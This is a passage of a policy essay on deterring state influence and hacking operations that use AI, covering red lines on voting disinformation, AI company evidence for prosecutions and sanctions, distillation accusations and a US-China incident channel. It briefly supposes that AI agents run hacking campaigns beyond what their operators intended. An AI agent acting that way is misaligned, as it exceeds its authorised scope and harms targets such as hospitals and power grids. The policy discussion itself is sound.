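A better line would describe the harm. It could bar states from giving voters false information about when, where or how to vote, from threatening them, and from impersonating election officials or emergency services. Emennet Pasargad's 2020 emails would have crossed it, whether a person or an AI wrote them. So would a cloned voice of an emergency official telling people in a flood zone to stay at home. The Chinese comments about American data centres would not, and AI companies and platforms could deal with those by closing accounts. Spreading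 false stories about candidates is among the most common operations, but a rule against it would require some official to decide which political claims are false.

AI agents can now carry out much of a hacking campaign with little supervision, so a state could blame an attack on an agent that went further than its operators intended. International law already holds states responsible for people who act on their instructions or under their control, as Stimson's 2025 report explains. Governments could announce that they will apply the same rule to AI agents and hold a state responsible if an agent it deploys damages a hospital or a power grid.

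Beijing and Moscow wouldn't need to sign anything for such a line to work as a threat, but they would have to know about it and believe the threat. A narrow line would also require them to give up less. Xi could accept giving up commercial hacking in 2015, and false voting instructions may likewise be of little use to Beijing, though they have been more useful to Tehran.

### Could an AI company's evidence support a charge?

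An AI company has an account's conversations, sign-up details and payment records. These often show what an operator did without reliably identifying the operator, but prosecutors need a person to charge and a sanctions office needs a name to list. OpenAI could not identify the contractor behind "Bogus Bylines", and Anthropic named a state but no individuals in the 2025 espionage campaign.

Companies may also worry that a court case would show operators how they were caught. According to Nguyen, an American indictment normally sets out what the accused did without explaining how investigators found out, whereas a criminal complaint comes with a sworn statement that often does. A complaint is faster because it needs no grand jury. Nguyen thinks it also stigmatises less because its evidence need not be fit for a trial, although both documents legally require only probable cause. An AI company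 that wanted to protect its detection methods would prefer an indictment, even though it takes longer.

Prosecutors can keep their evidence secret only while no defendant comes to court. Nguyen calls a bare indictment an efficient "bluff" for this reason, but warns prosecutors never to bluff without evidence, because a defendant can always appear. Concord did, through its lawyers, and won the right to see the prosecution's material. A Russian marketing firm charged on the basis of ChatGPT logs could likewise ask to see those logs.

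Sanctions require less proof than convictions, so evidence from AI companies may be more useful for sanctions, particularly in Europe. EU sanctions listings already rest on open sources, and a detailed company report would count as one. But judges may later review a listing, and a report that gives conclusions without technical details, as Anthropic's first one did, would be easy to challenge.

The strongest evidence may also implicate a partner rather than a rival. In the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood that Anthropic linked to the United Arab Emirates, the operator's instructions named the officials who were to receive the work. Few cases against Russia or China are as complete, but the Emirates are an American partner, and no public charge or sanctions listing is known to have followed. If Western governments act on company evidence only against their rivals, those rivals will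 reasonably conclude that they are being punished for who they are, which raises p0.

Closing the FBI task force removed an obvious place for American companies to send such evidence. Lausberg notes that companies in the EU also lack a single point of contact across the member states, and that data protection law limits what they and governments can tell each other. Britain has done more to build regular exchanges with companies about sanctions and their effects.

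A workable arrangement could start with the "common evidentiary standards" that the Geneva workshop discussed. A company would report which accounts it had banned, what they had done, and how confident it was about who ran them. It would keep the conversations and hand them over only under a court order. The government would tell the company which names or servers it had matched to the accounts, so the company could find the operators if they came back. Both would publish yearly totals, including mistakes. This would be slower than informal tips but would protect honest users better, and a company could still ban the accounts at once.

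### Copied models and a channel to Beijing

The US government has lately put more public effort into accusing China of copying AI models than of misusing them. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026).

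The distillation accusation is a poor model for a red line because the two governments do not agree that anyone has broken a rule. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). In 2015, by contrast, Xi agreed in public that stealing trade secrets for commercial gain was wrong. The advantage to China is also much larger this time. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

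Punishment might still affect some of the six. Alibaba, unlike a police officer in Beijing, has foreign customers and investors to lose. If punishment reduced copying, it would also make company bans more effective, because the Chinese substitutes would be weaker. But if Washington sanctioned Chinese AI firms for copying, Beijing would suffer whether or not its police ran fake accounts, so those sanctions would not discourage the accounts. Governments that want to deter both copying and fake accounts would have to keep the two penalties separate and say so.

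After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Washington could use the channel to threaten sanctions clearly and leave Beijing time to change course, as Nguyen recommends. It could make the threat in private, attach the evidence and set a date by which the activity should stop. China could use the channel to deny an operation and offer proof before an accusation became public, which would lower the risk of punishment for something it had not done. It isn't clear that a covert campaign would count as an incident. China also walked out of an earlier working group on cyber issues after the 2014 indictment, so the channel may close after the first damaging accusation.

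### The case against more punishment

Free speech is the most serious objection inside a democracy. The Brennan Center explains that under the First Amendment, the American government may not restrict what citizens say or read just because a foreign state likes it. The government may expose the foreign source and charge foreigners who break other laws, for example by hiding their role or laundering money. Wang's case stayed within that limit because her crime was acting for China without notifying the attorney general. She could lawfully have published the same essay on her own initiative.

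Sanctions are blunter than indictments because officials impose them without a trial, and people who keep working with a listed organisation may break the law. Listing Dark Clark's fake think tank could have hurt the Latin American researchers who did not know who was paying them. Governments would reduce this harm if they tied listings to concealment and payment, and warned unwitting staff before penalising them. Even then, a government could start to treat domestic opponents as foreign agents.

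Politicians can also misuse accusations of foreign interference. In 2026 Trump accused China of interfering in American elections but said this would not affect Xi's September visit. PBS News' *Trump reluctant to pressure China after claiming election interference* reports that an intelligence assessment Trump received in January 2021 found that China had considered influence efforts in the 2020 election but did not deploy them. If the assessment was right, China held back and was blamed anyway. It also learned that the accusation carried no penalty, and both lessons weaken deterrence. An administration can just as easily ignore an operation that helps it. Lawfare describes how many on the American right came to see the subject of foreign interference as a plot against Trump, which helps to explain why the government dismantled so much of the work against it. An independent body that published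 its evidence under a fixed standard would be harder to dismiss, but Stimson considers an international one unlikely.

The risk of retaliation limits how severe any penalty can be. Stimson's 2025 report argues that states avoid harsh punishments for spying because they spy too and would face the same treatment. The CEPA commentary goes much further than most and describes a hypothetical in which Europe answers a Russian-linked blackout in Warsaw with one in Kaliningrad or St Petersburg. That would be out of all proportion to a fake news site, and the risk of escalation would make the threat hard to believe. If an AI company supplied evidence against Chinese police, China might also put its employees on a wanted list, as it did with three alleged American agents after the Harbin games.

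The hardest objection concerns democracies' own conduct. Stimson suspects that capable states avoid clear rules partly because they benefit from not having them. The United States would lose little by promising never to send foreign voters false polling dates. A rule against covert lies about public health would restrict it more, because the American military's campaign against the Chinese vaccine in the Philippines would have broken that rule.
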